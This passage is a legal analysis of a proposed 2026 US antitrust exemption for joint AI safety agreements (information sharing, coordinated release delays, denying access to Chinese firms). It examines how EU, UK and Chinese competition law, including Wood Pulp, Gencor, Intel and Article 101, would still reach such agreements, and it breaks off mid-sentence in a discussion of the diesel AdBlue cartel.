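# Limits of a US antitrust exemption for AI safety agreements under EU, UK and Chinese competition law

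## What a US exemption for AI safety agreements would cover

Antitrust law, called competition law in most countries outside the United States, limits what rival companies may agree to do. It mainly targets cartels, in which sellers agree to raise prices or restrict supply instead of competing. AI safety agreements come close to what the law prohibits because the companies best placed to make them are direct competitors. If the leading American developers agree to withhold their strongest models until certain tests are complete, they also agree not to compete to release those models sooner.

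In 2026, members of Congress proposed removing part of this legal risk with an exemption, a statutory rule that specified conduct does not violate the antitrust laws the statute names. Only US enforcers and courts would have to honor it. The European Union, the United Kingdom and China have their own competition laws, and an agreement between developers in San Francisco can affect buyers and rivals in all three. A developer relying on the exemption would therefore need to know what it covers in the US and which foreign laws still apply to the agreement.

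### Why safety agreements between competitors carry antitrust risk

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition, as Felstead explained in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). A small group of agreements is illegal "per se", which means that the court hears no justification and the defendants are liable once the plaintiff proves that the agreement exists.

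Price-fixing between competitors belongs to the per se group, and so does an agreement to limit output. When all the rivals supply less, or supply later, buyers cannot turn to the seller who would have moved first, and the sellers can charge more for what they already offer. A joint delay of AI models fits this description fairly well, because the developers agree not to release anything better for a set period while their subscribers keep paying the same fee for older models.

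Even if a developer escaped the per se rule and could defend the delay on its merits, safety would be a difficult defense under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had banned competitive bidding among its members and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act rests on Congress's judgment that competition gives better results, and a defendant cannot reopen that judgment for its own industry. Felstead thought a court might look more favorably on a monitored pause triggered by test results, since the risks of AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction, but cited no ruling to that effect. A company's general counsel also has to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and state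 attorneys general, who are not bound by federal enforcement policy.

### Three sample agreements

The risk varies a good deal with what the developers agree to do, and three examples will serve to test each law in turn.

Under the **information-sharing agreement**, developers exchange data on attacks, dangerous capabilities and safety tests. The data might include the network origins of suspicious accounts or patterns in their behavior. The risk is the lowest of the three agreements because nobody promises to sell less, although test results can reveal when a rival plans its next release. Lawyers have still been cautious. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an August 2026 Just Security article, recounts testimony by Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. He said members had taken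 a conservative approach even to discussing how to identify "distillation", which is training a new model on the outputs of another company's model, and had not discussed how to counter it.

Under the **release-delay agreement**, four US developers hold back every model above a set capability level for 90 days. This is the nearest of the three to a classic output limit, but the legal risk depends on the design. Felstead compared several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses, and others then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal exposure. If each contracts separately with a common auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct pact, but one firm's failed test still restricts another firm's output.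 A formal pact carries the most legal risk, because the commitment, verification and penalties for defection that make a pause credible are also the evidence a plaintiff needs.

The **access-denial agreement** is a joint refusal by developers to serve accounts linked to Chinese AI companies. It is meant to stop distillation, which Meserole said had helped to cut the American lead from 12 to 18 months down to four to six. A single developer that closes such accounts achieves little, because the Chinese company can distill a comparable model from another developer. But antitrust law treats a joint refusal to deal as a boycott, and courts have at times also condemned boycotts per se.

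### The July 2026 bill

On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, numbered S. 5105. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced it in the House as H.R. 9914. Everything in it hangs on a list of "covered" security risks. An agreement has to address the potential of an AI system to do at least one of the following:

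- fall into the hands of a covered nation (China, Russia, North Korea or Iran), or of an entity which that nation owns, controls or directs, through theft, distillation or other means that seriously threaten national security;
- substantially help someone build or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
- disrupt critical infrastructure with a significant effect on security, public health or safety;
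- substantially weaken the ability of developers, users or authorities to monitor, contain or shut down the system;
- improve AI capabilities autonomously, so as to create a substantial risk of any of the above;
- be open to unauthorized access, including automated querying for the purpose of distillation, that creates such a risk or serves a covered nation.

The list covers loss of control broadly but omits social harms. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development in September, includes serious economic disruption among the dangers. The bill would not protect developers who delayed a model to avoid disrupting the labor market.

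The bill would exempt two kinds of conduct. Under section 3(a)(1), companies may exchange information or assistance about a covered risk, in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of dealing with it. "Assistance" includes software, data and staff, and the purpose still counts as "exclusive" if an insubstantial part of the action serves other ends. Under section 3(a)(2), companies may coordinate or enter into agreements to reduce covered risks by delaying or otherwise limiting the release, use, development, training or testing of AI. They must first send written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction to the Assistant Attorney General who heads the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice (DOJ). The bill does not require approval or a waiting period, and it sets no maximum length for a delay.

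The information-sharing agreement fits section 3(a)(1) well, provided that the companies receiving data use it only for security and have reasonable internal controls to keep it from staff such as the sales team. The shared information must not include prices or costs. The release-delay agreement fits section 3(a)(2), but the developers would have to connect their capability level to a covered risk. A threshold at which a model gives real help with a biological weapon would qualify, but a general benchmark score probably would not.

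The bill is less clear about the access-denial agreement. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) describes the bill as explicitly prohibiting boycotts. The prohibition in the U.S. Senate text is narrower, because the list of things the exemption does not permit (price-fixing, market allocation, monopolization, boycotts, exchange of price or cost information) applies only to section 3(a)(1). Developers could therefore argue that a joint refusal to serve certain accounts is an agreement "otherwise limiting" the use of AI, send notice, and claim the exemption under section 3(a)(2). The argument is reasonable, but a court that looked to the sponsors' stated purpose might reject it. Developers may also struggle to prove that the Chinese state owns, controls or directs a private Chinese company, so they might do better to rely on the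 risk of unauthorized access and show what the distilled model could help someone do.

The exemption is an affirmative defense, so it matters only once someone sues, and the defendants must raise it. They must then prove that they more likely than not acted in good faith and exclusively for security. The obvious weakness is mixed motives. A 90-day delay also gives each developer a break from expensive competition, and a plaintiff's lawyers would search internal messages for evidence that this was part of the reason for it.

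The Attorney General can also ask a court for an injunction. The exemption does not protect developers from one if they fail to carry their burden, or if the Attorney General shows that their conduct is reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall. Anthropic itself has warned, in an essay that Felstead discussed, that a slowdown which lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. A government that disliked a joint delay could cite that warning to argue the second ground. If the court granted the injunction, the delay would have to stop, but developers who had proved good faith and purpose would keep their defense against damages for the period before the injunction.

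### How the June amendment differed

Latta's earlier proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), dated June 18, shares most of its language with the July bill, including the affirmative defense and the burden of proof. Most of the differences make the July bill more favorable to developers.

| | Latta amendment, June 2026 | Schiff–Banks bill, July 2026 |
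|---|---|---|
| Protected conduct on delays | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate strategies for a delay | Coordinating, or entering into agreements, to delay or limit AI |
| Recipient of notice | Attorney General and Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Head of DOJ's Antitrust Division |
| What defeats the protection, beyond a failure of proof | Either agency determines that the companies lack good faith or are unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts | Attorney General shows a likely overall increase in covered risks (injunctions only) |
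| Distillation | Under unauthorized access | Under unauthorized access and under threats from covered nations |

Read strictly, the June amendment protects discussion of a delay but not the delay itself. The notice clause refers to a "proposed coordinated delay", which suggests that the delay is also covered. A company signing the release-delay agreement would have had to rely on that implication until the July wording removed the doubt.

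The change in the enforcers' role matters more. Under the July bill the government has to persuade a court, whereas under the U.S. House amendment the exemption would end once either agency determined that the companies were acting unreasonably or in bad faith. The amendment sets no procedure or standard of evidence for that determination. A developer could meet every condition and still lose its defense, including against private plaintiffs, because a new official viewed the arrangement less favorably.

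### Notice and a certificate

Both texts would give a developer a defense, which for delays would depend on prior notice. Neither would give a certificate, meaning a US agency's written decision that a particular agreement qualifies for an exemption. The four developers in the release-delay example could begin as soon as they send their letter to DOJ, but they would know no more than before about whether their agreement is lawful. DOJ's silence would not be consent, and two years later a jury could decide that the purpose was not exclusive enough.

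With a certificate, the developers would describe their agreement to an agency, which would examine it and decide whether to approve it, perhaps with conditions, before they acted on it. US law already has such a scheme for exporters. Under the Export Trading Company Act of 1982, the Department of Commerce, with DOJ's agreement, can issue a certificate of review for export activities that an applicant describes. The holder then faces no criminal prosecution or triple damages for conduct within the certificate's terms. Injured parties may still sue for their actual loss, but the court presumes that the certified conduct is lawful.

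A certificate for AI agreements would also produce a reasoned decision, at least partly public, that a judge or a foreign authority could read. A notice contains only the companies' own account, which the July bill would keep confidential.

Certification can be slow. The Commerce Department has 90 days to decide on an export certificate, which is as long as the whole delay in the running example. Just Security makes the same criticism of two existing ways to get assurance in advance, DOJ business review letters and FTC advisory opinions, which often take months. A defense that requires no prior approval seems better for the information-sharing agreement, because an attack may be under way. The case for a certificate is much stronger for the release-delay agreement, because developers can plan it ahead, it restricts competition more, and its legality is harder to predict.

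### Which laws the exemption would switch off

Both texts exempt conduct from "the antitrust laws" and take their definition of that phrase from section 102 of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which let companies share data on computer attacks. The definition, at title 6, section 1501(2) of the US Code, covers the laws listed in section 1 of the Clayton Act of 1914, chiefly the Sherman Act and the Clayton Act itself. It also covers section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, as far as that section concerns unfair methods of competition, and state antitrust law, as far as it is consistent with the federal statutes.

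The exemption's coverage of state law is useful because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs often sue under state statutes. The U.S. Senate text treats these laws as consistent to the extent that they do not conflict, apparently so that a partial mismatch with the Sherman Act would not put a whole state statute outside the exemption. Section 5's consumer protection ban on deceptive practices stays in force, so the exemption would not protect a developer that misled subscribers about the reason for a delay.

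The definition includes no foreign law. It omits Article 101 of the EU treaty, the Chapter I prohibition in the UK's Competition Act 1998 and China's Anti-Monopoly Law, and Congress could not have suspended those laws by naming them. The omission is easy to miss because the exemption is not limited to American companies. It covers any "non-Federal entity", which the 2015 act defines to include private companies and exclude foreign powers. A French developer could join the release-delay agreement and have the full US defense, but its exposure under French and EU competition law would not change.

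### Where the debate stood in December 2026

Congress does not appear to have enacted any of these texts by early December 2026. The closest attempt was in the annual defense policy bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because it passes every year. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the bill earlier in the year, but there is no sign that the provision became law.

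Until September, the exemption had been mainly a measure against China. The sponsors' July announcement is almost entirely about espionage and theft, carries an endorsement from Google, and does not mention joint delays. On September 12, Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a more ambitious request, asking Washington to mediate safety talks between developers or at least issue a "narrow waiver" for them, as Huamani reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies need not wait for an exemption. More than a thousand people at AI companies had already asked in July for some mechanism to pace development, according to Constantin's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (2026).

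The official reaction was cold. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said three days later that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, because regulation keeps new rivals out. He was giving a personal opinion, as Godoy noted in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026), but an enforcer with this opinion could have ended the exemption under the June amendment. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and Law360 reported the administration's view under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Republican Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies.

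On September 18, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying users. Huamani reports that they claim the companies agreed to slow down when their leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, and that subscribers will get less for their money as a result. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking Congress for an exemption. The hard question in the case is whether an essay and some approving replies amount to an agreement. The July bill would not have protected the defendants even if it had been in force, since nobody reported sending DOJ a notice that named a covered risk before the exchange began.

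Many antitrust specialists would prefer guidance from the agencies to an act of Congress. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of experts in November, most opposed an exemption and wanted DOJ or the FTC to explain what is allowed. One respondent cited a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another noted that agencies can amend or withdraw guidance as the technology changes, whereas a statute tends to stay in place. The Chamber did not count the answers or attribute them by name, so they show only a tendency among specialists. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, makes a similar argument in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, saying that existing routes leave developers more room than the talk of a waiver suggests.

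DOJ and the FTC set a precedent for guidance in April 2014, when they declared that antitrust law should not obstruct the legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Companies remained nervous, and Congress passed the 2015 act 20 months later. Just Security concludes that guidance is a good first step but not enough, because a statement of the agencies' intentions does not bind private plaintiffs or the states. Its two writers are not neutral, since their organization, the Law Reform Institute, contributed to the July bill and supports it. But they are right on this point. Private subscribers brought the September lawsuit, and no agency statement could have prevented that kind of case. The ease of withdrawing guidance can also be a drawback. DOJ and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. They have since asked for public comments on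 a replacement, but had issued nothing on AI security by August 2026.

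## When foreign competition law applies to an agreement made in the United States

Each country decides how far its competition law reaches, so developers cannot avoid a foreign investigation just by signing under California law and running every affected model on American servers. Jurisdiction depends on the link between the agreement and the foreign market, and EU, UK and Chinese law each define that link slightly differently.

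### Wood Pulp and the place of implementation

The leading EU case concerned a much older American exemption. The Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918 lets US exporters form associations to sell abroad, and exempts them from the Sherman Act as long as they do not restrain trade inside the United States or the exports of American competitors. One such association was the Pulp, Paper and Paperboard Export Association, known as KEA after its former name, the Kraft Export Association. Its members, which included Weyerhaeuser and Scott Paper, could agree on export prices at meetings of its Pulp Group. A price agreed unanimously by those present also bound absent members.

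The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, investigated the pulp industry in 1977, opened proceedings in September 1981 and issued its decision in December 1984. It found that producers based outside the European Community, the EU's predecessor, had coordinated both the prices they announced to European customers each quarter and the prices they charged. KEA had recommended prices to its members, and a Finnish sales organization had exchanged price data with rivals through a Swiss trust company. According to the Commission, the coordination affected 60% of the pulp consumed in the Community. The Commission fined the producers, who argued in court that the Community could not regulate conduct abroad merely because it had economic effects in Europe.

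In *Ahlström v Commission* (1988), usually called *Wood Pulp*, the European Court of Justice divided an infringement into two parts, forming the agreement and implementing it. Under what became known as the implementation test, jurisdiction depends on where companies implement the agreement, because they could otherwise evade the law by forming it elsewhere. The pulp producers had implemented theirs in the Community by selling there at coordinated prices. It made no difference whether they sold directly or through subsidiaries, agents or branches.

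KEA's members also argued that the Commission was interfering with Congress's choice to promote exports through the Webb-Pomerene Act. They relied on a supposed rule of international law under which states must act with moderation if their laws give a person contradictory orders. The court did not decide whether the rule exists, because it found no contradiction. The Act exempted export cartels from US law but did not require anyone to form one, so an American exporter could obey both legal systems by setting its own prices. The court also noted that the US authorities had raised no objection when the Commission consulted them.

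The same reasoning would apply to the July 2026 bill, because the Senate text does not require anyone to share data or hold back a model. A developer could comply with both US and EU law by not joining the agreement.

The court annulled the decision against KEA, though not because of its exemption. It did so because KEA's price recommendations were indistinguishable from its members' own agreements and KEA had played no separate part in carrying out those agreements. Its members remained in the case. AI developers would likewise gain no protection by coordinating through a body such as the Frontier Model Forum, and a body that verified compliance or penalized developers that broke the agreement would have the separate role that KEA lacked.

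In March 1993, 16 years after the investigation began, the court annulled the central finding, that the producers had colluded on announced prices, and canceled most of the fines, but its ruling on jurisdiction stood. Parallel announcements could prove collusion only if no other explanation was plausible, and economists appointed by the court thought the structure of the market explained them. Developers with a signed release-delay agreement could not use the same defense, because the document would prove the coordination.

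### Foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects

The implementation test suits a price cartel, whose members sell in Europe at the agreed price, but it is harder to apply to an agreement not to sell. Developers that withhold a new model from Europe could argue that they have implemented nothing there. The Commission might answer that the agreement has changed the conditions under which they still sell older models in Europe, but this is open to dispute.

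Under the effects test, it matters much less. A US appeals court developed this test in the *Alcoa* case of 1945, and the EU courts accepted it in stages. The first stage was a merger case, the Court of First Instance's *Gencor Ltd v Commission of the European Communities* (1999). Gencor and Lonrho wanted to combine their South African platinum businesses. South Africa's competition authority had no concerns, but the Commission prohibited the merger because it would have left two companies dominating the world market. The court held that international law allows the EU to act if it is foreseeable that a merger will have an immediate and substantial effect there. It then applied each element:

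- **Immediate.** The two companies would have become dominant only in the medium term, when Russian stocks of platinum ran out. The court still found an immediate effect, because the merger would directly create a market structure that made abuse economically rational, whether or not anyone had yet decided to abuse it.
- **Substantial.** Western Europe accounted for about 20% of world demand. This level of sales, with the merged company's market share in Europe, was enough for jurisdiction, and the court also counted the sales of the other dominant company. Gencor had pointed out that Japan bought more than twice as much platinum as Europe, but the court held that effects elsewhere do not prevent the EU from acting.
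- **Foreseeable.** Europe was part of the world market, so anyone could foresee that dominance of that market would harm competition in Europe too.

The European Court of Justice's *Intel Corporation Inc v European Commission* (2017) extended the test beyond mergers. The Commission had fined Intel €1.06 billion for abusing a dominant position, partly by paying computer makers to delay, cancel or restrict products containing chips from its rival AMD. Intel objected that some of its agreements with Lenovo, a Chinese company, concerned a small number of chips for delivery in China. The court held that an effect need only be probable to count as foreseeable. It also held that the Commission could assess Intel's conduct as a whole, without proving a substantial effect from each agreement, because the Lenovo agreements were part of a strategy to shut AMD out of the main sales channels. The court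 sent the case back to the lower court for errors in its treatment of Intel's rebates, but the ruling on jurisdiction stood.

A passage in *Intel* about the postponed worldwide launch of certain computers is very close to the release-delay example. The evidence showed planned sales in a region covering Europe, the Middle East and Africa, which was enough for the court to find at least potential effects in the European Economic Area (EEA), the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Intel suggested that all of the computers might have been meant for other parts of the region, but the court dismissed this as speculation. If AI developers had planned to launch a model worldwide, their product schedules could supply similar evidence.

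The most recent rulings make jurisdiction even easier to establish. On February 26, 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected almost all the arguments of airlines that had coordinated surcharges on air freight (*Airfreight cartel*, 2026). It confirmed that the Commission needs to satisfy only one of two tests, implementation or effects. The airlines had made almost all their sales of freight into Europe outside the EEA, according to *Final boarding call*, an analysis by the law firm Macfarlanes. But higher freight charges were likely to make imported goods more expensive for European consumers, and this indirect effect was enough. The Commission need only show that the conduct is "liable" to have an immediate and substantial effect, which is less than it must prove to show that an agreement has anticompetitive effects. Developers whose agreement affects Europe are therefore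 better advised to prepare a defense on the merits than to rely on having made it in the United States.

### The UK's wider test since 2025

Until the end of 2024, developers had a better territorial argument in the UK. The Chapter I prohibition covered only agreements that the parties implemented, or intended to implement, in the UK, as the law firm RPC (2024) explained. Four companies that withheld a model in California could have argued that they had not implemented their agreement in the UK.

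The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 largely closed this gap by rewriting section 2 of the *Competition Act 1998* for agreements made on or after January 1, 2025. If the parties implement their agreement in the UK, or intend to, it is now enough that the agreement may affect trade there. Otherwise, it must be likely to have an "immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect" on trade within the UK, which is the *Gencor* test, now in statute. In both cases the agreement must also have the object or effect of restricting competition within the UK.

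The amendment was a reversal for the UK, which had long opposed American courts' use of the effects test. In 1980, Parliament even passed the Protection of Trading Interests Act to shield British companies from US antitrust judgments.

Section 2 also makes a prohibited agreement void. If a release-delay agreement breached the Chapter I prohibition, an English court would not enforce any financial penalty it set for launching early against a developer that did so.

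### China's shorter test, and other countries

Article 2 of China's Anti-Monopoly Law covers monopolistic conduct inside China, and conduct abroad that eliminates or restricts competition in the Chinese domestic market. Its text does not require the effect to be immediate, substantial or foreseeable. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which enforces the law, therefore has fewer conditions to meet than the European Commission before applying the law to conduct abroad.

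OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could argue that an American agreement would not restrict competition in mainland China, because they have not offered their main AI models to customers there. Chinese developers have used the models anyway. According to Senator Schiff's office in *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), Anthropic caught Chinese labs using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. SAMR might not want to defend access obtained by fraud. But Article 2 does not require the foreign companies to sell anything in China, and SAMR could argue that cutting off a technical input weakens competition between Chinese developers.

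Several other countries apply their competition laws to foreign conduct with domestic effects. India's Competition Act covers agreements made abroad if they have an appreciable adverse effect on competition in India, and South Korea and Brazil have comparable provisions. In 2017, Japan's Supreme Court upheld a penalty for a foreign cartel in television tubes because Japanese manufacturers had negotiated the purchases, even though the tubes went to factories in Southeast Asia. A developer with customers worldwide should check these laws too.

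### Applying the tests to the three agreements

The **release-delay agreement** would almost certainly fall under EU and UK law if it applied worldwide, because it would cover four leading suppliers and European customers would go without the new models from the first day. The developers' best argument is that 90 days is too short for a substantial effect, since *Gencor* describes a lasting change in the market. But *Gencor* was a merger case, and *Intel* treated the postponed launch of individual computer models as relevant conduct. Developers also release new models every few months, so 90 days is a large part of a model's commercial life. Chinese jurisdiction is less certain because the developers would be withholding models that they do not officially sell in China.

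The developers could try to avoid foreign law by limiting the delay to US customers and releasing the models abroad on schedule. The July bill would allow this because it does not require a restriction to be worldwide. Such an agreement would not be implemented in Europe, and European customers would get the new models before Americans.

Some risk would remain, because many American software companies build products on these models and sell them in Europe. If the delay held back those products, European users would be affected indirectly, much as European consumers paid for surcharges on freight sold in Asia. The Commission would have to show that this effect was foreseeable, immediate and substantial, which seems harder when those users can already buy the new models directly. The developers would need launch plans showing that European releases were going ahead. If a company prepares a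 single global launch, a delay for US customers may delay everyone, and *Intel* suggests that a court would give little weight to an unsupported claim that it would not.

The greater problem with a US-only delay is practical, because a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would be just as dangerous if it were released only abroad. Limiting the agreement to the United States would reduce the legal risk abroad but give up most of its safety benefit, and a US court might then doubt that safety was its exclusive purpose.

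The **access-denial agreement** is the most clearly exposed to Chinese law. SAMR could describe it as foreign rivals jointly restricting competition in the Chinese market, which Article 2 covers.

The same agreement could also fall under EU and UK law. If the developers closed the accounts of a Chinese company's subsidiary in Paris or London, they would be implementing the agreement there. Even if they closed only accounts in China, they could weaken competition in Europe by weakening the Chinese models that compete with American ones for European customers. *Intel* helps the Commission here because Intel's agreements over chips for delivery in China counted as part of a wider plan to exclude a rival. The developers could reply that the effect on Europe is neither immediate nor easy to measure, since it depends on how much Chinese models owe to distillation. That would be hard to argue after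 they told Congress that distillation had erased much of the American lead.

The **information-sharing agreement** has the weakest link to foreign markets. If developers exchange only the network addresses of attackers or the details of a dangerous capability, the exchange seems unlikely to have a substantial effect on trade in Europe, even though it concerns services that they sell there. Such an effect is more likely if the recipients use a rival's test results to time their own European launches. The Commission's complaint about the Finnish pulp producers shows that it may pursue an information exchange that takes place outside the EU. However, that case involved data about prices, and the July bill would not let AI developers share price data.

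### Permission and compulsion

If foreign law applies, the developers may argue that the US government approved their agreement. The EU courts rejected this argument for an exemption in *Wood Pulp* and for a clearance in *Gencor*. In *Gencor*, South Africa had found no competition problem with a platinum merger but had not required it, so the court saw no conflict between South African and EU law.

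US courts have applied the same rule to foreign companies. In *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993), US states and private plaintiffs accused London reinsurers of conspiring to change the terms of liability insurance in the United States. The reinsurers argued that their conduct was lawful under Britain's regulatory system. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that there was no true conflict between British and US law, because British law did not require the conduct that US law prohibited. An American developer that objected to EU law overriding a US exemption would therefore be objecting to a rule that US courts also apply.

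Comity, one authority's voluntary regard for another country's interests, could in principle lead to a more generous result. In *Timberlane Lumber Co. v. Bank of America* (1976), a US appeals court asked judges to weigh factors such as the degree of conflict with foreign law and the relative importance of the effects in each country before applying antitrust law abroad. A European court taking that approach might consider why Congress wanted developers to coordinate and how serious the danger was. Cedric Ryngaert argues for this kind of balancing in a Unijuris commentary, *Gencor Ltd v Commission of the European Communities* (2014). He says that South Africa lost some of its freedom to set economic policy when the Commission blocked the merger in that case, even though South Africa had not ordered the companies to merge.

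Ryngaert is right that a decision not to regulate can be a real policy. But any government could then protect its exporters from foreign competition law by passing an exemption, and export cartels are the obvious case for abuse. The European Court of Justice has not accepted the argument. When Canadian producers raised comity in *Wood Pulp*, the court treated it as another challenge to the jurisdiction it had already upheld. Comity can still help an official decide whether to open a case, but a developer cannot safely rely on it in court.

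Compulsion is a stronger defense. Under EU law, companies do not infringe Article 101 if legislation requires the anticompetitive conduct or leaves them no room to compete. A foreign government's rules can count. In the Air Freight litigation, the EU's General Court accepted SAS Cargo's defense for flights from Thailand, where the Department of Aviation had itself set the rate of a surcharge, but rejected it for flights from Hong Kong, Japan, India and Singapore. SAS Cargo argued on appeal that a non-EU government should only have to regulate or encourage the conduct, but the Court of Justice disagreed in 2026. The airlines had no defense if they could have avoided the harm to competition by acting independently. Macfarlanes concludes that mere authorization or encouragement may at most reduce the fine.

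The Chinese vitamin C litigation shows how hard it can be to prove compulsion. American buyers sued Chinese manufacturers in 2005 for fixing export prices, and the manufacturers said that Chinese law had required them to do it. China's Ministry of Commerce supported them in a formal statement to the court. A jury found against them in 2013, and the trial court awarded about $147 million. An appeals court threw out the judgment in 2016, treating the ministry's account of Chinese law as binding. In 2018, the Supreme Court unanimously held that American judges owe such a statement respectful consideration but may look at other evidence, such as China's earlier report to the World Trade Organization that it had stopped controlling vitamin C exports. The appeals court examined the law again, found that China had required the price-fixing, and dismissed the case on grounds of comity in 2021, 16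 years after the buyers sued.

### Would an order to delay protect developers better?

If Congress required developers to hold back models above a set capability level for 90 days, instead of exempting a joint delay, they would probably have a much better defense in the EU than under the July bill, provided that the law left them no relevant choice. It would have to set the threshold, the dates and the countries covered. If it required a delay of at least 30 days and the developers agreed on 90, the other 60 would be their own decision. If it covered only releases in the United States, they would remain free to release in Europe and would have no defense for jointly deciding not to. An instruction to "coordinate an appropriate delay" would give them an even weaker defense, because it would leave almost every decision to them.

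Even a precise order does not guarantee the developers a successful defence under the case law. The Thai surcharge applied to flights leaving Thailand, whereas a US order could determine what people in Europe may buy. The developers could argue that the order likewise regulates exports from American territory, but no EU court has ruled on that argument in a case about a worldwide product delay.

A US government order would help less in the UK. The Chapter I prohibition does not apply to agreements made to comply with a legal requirement, but *Schedule 3 General Exclusions* defines this as a requirement under UK legislation or the agreements on Britain's withdrawal from the EU. The 2017 version also recognized EU law and the law of other member states, if it had legal effect in the UK. A US order does not appear to qualify under either version. China's Anti-Monopoly Law contains no express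 defense for conduct ordered by a foreign government, and SAMR would have little reason to create one for an American measure aimed at Chinese companies.

An order could still help in all three jurisdictions if Congress addressed it to each developer separately. Article 101, the Chapter I prohibition and China's rules on monopoly agreements apply only when companies coordinate in some form. Four developers that each obey the same regulation have not coordinated, so they would not need to prove a compulsion defense. The same reasoning applies to access denial, because if US law prohibited each developer from serving named Chinese companies, none would need a promise from its rivals. The developers would have to avoid adding private arrangements, such as a common date for ending the delay or a longer list of banned customers, because a competition authority could treat those as a separate agreement.

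Such an order would also make most of the US exemption unnecessary, since developers acting separately under a legal duty face little risk of liability under section 1 of the Sherman Act. But it would be a form of AI regulation, which the Trump administration rejected in September 2026, and Congress, rather than the companies, would have to choose the capability threshold and the length of the delay.

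## Testing an AI safety agreement under EU Article 101

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that may affect trade between member states and that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Article 101(2) makes those agreements void, and Article 101(3) exempts agreements that meet four conditions. Developers can therefore argue under Article 101(1) that, because of its safety purpose, their agreement does not restrict competition, or under Article 101(3) that its safety benefits outweigh the restriction.

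Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, considered both possibilities for fourteen kinds of cooperation between AI companies, from information exchange to the "Assist Clause" in OpenAI's charter, a promise to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious rival that is close to building highly advanced AI. They concluded that such cooperation should not raise serious concerns if companies structure it carefully. After their article appeared in spring 2021, the European Commission fined carmakers that July for jointly limiting a technology, and in December 2023 the Court of Justice narrowed one of the main public-interest defenses. The release-delay agreement is therefore harder to defend now than their conclusion suggests.

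### Agreement and effect on trade

Article 101 covers agreements between companies, even without a signed contract, as well as decisions by trade associations and "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the Court of Justice held that a single meeting between competitors can be enough for a concerted practice. The Court presumes that companies that stay in the market act on what they learned at the meeting.

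A formal agreement to delay releases clearly meets Article 101's requirement of coordination between companies, but it is less clear whether public statements do. The Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines on cooperation between competitors say that an announcement can form part of a concerted practice if it signals a company's plans to its rivals. The September 2026 exchange between Amodei and Altman, which led subscribers to sue in California, could raise the same issue in the EU, although a general appeal to slow down reveals much less about a company's plans than a launch date does.

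The condition that an agreement may affect trade between member states separates EU law from national competition law, and is easy to meet. The Commission presumes that an agreement has no appreciable effect on such trade if the parties' combined market share is at most 5% and their combined EU turnover in the products it covers is at most €40 million. Four leading developers that sell throughout the EU would exceed both figures.

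### Restriction by object and the car emissions cartel

A restriction by object is an agreement so harmful to competition by nature that an authority need not prove its actual effects. The EU courts identify one by examining the agreement's terms, aims, and economic and legal context, and since *Cartes Bancaires* (2014) they have held that the category must be interpreted narrowly. For any other agreement, the authority has to compare the market with what it would have been without the agreement.

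Article 101(1)(b) lists agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment" as an example of prohibited conduct. A joint delay limits the supply of new models. If the developers also paused training, as the July 2026 bill in Congress would allow, they would limit technical development more directly.

The Commission's most relevant decision concerns diesel cars. Many diesel cars inject a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust to break down harmful nitrogen oxides. A car with a larger tank can use more of the solution or go longer between refills. At regular technical meetings between 2009 and 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group agreed on tank sizes and refill ranges, and shared an estimate of average AdBlue consumption. Each thus learned that the others did not plan to clean exhaust gases better than the law required, although all of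 them had the technology to do so.

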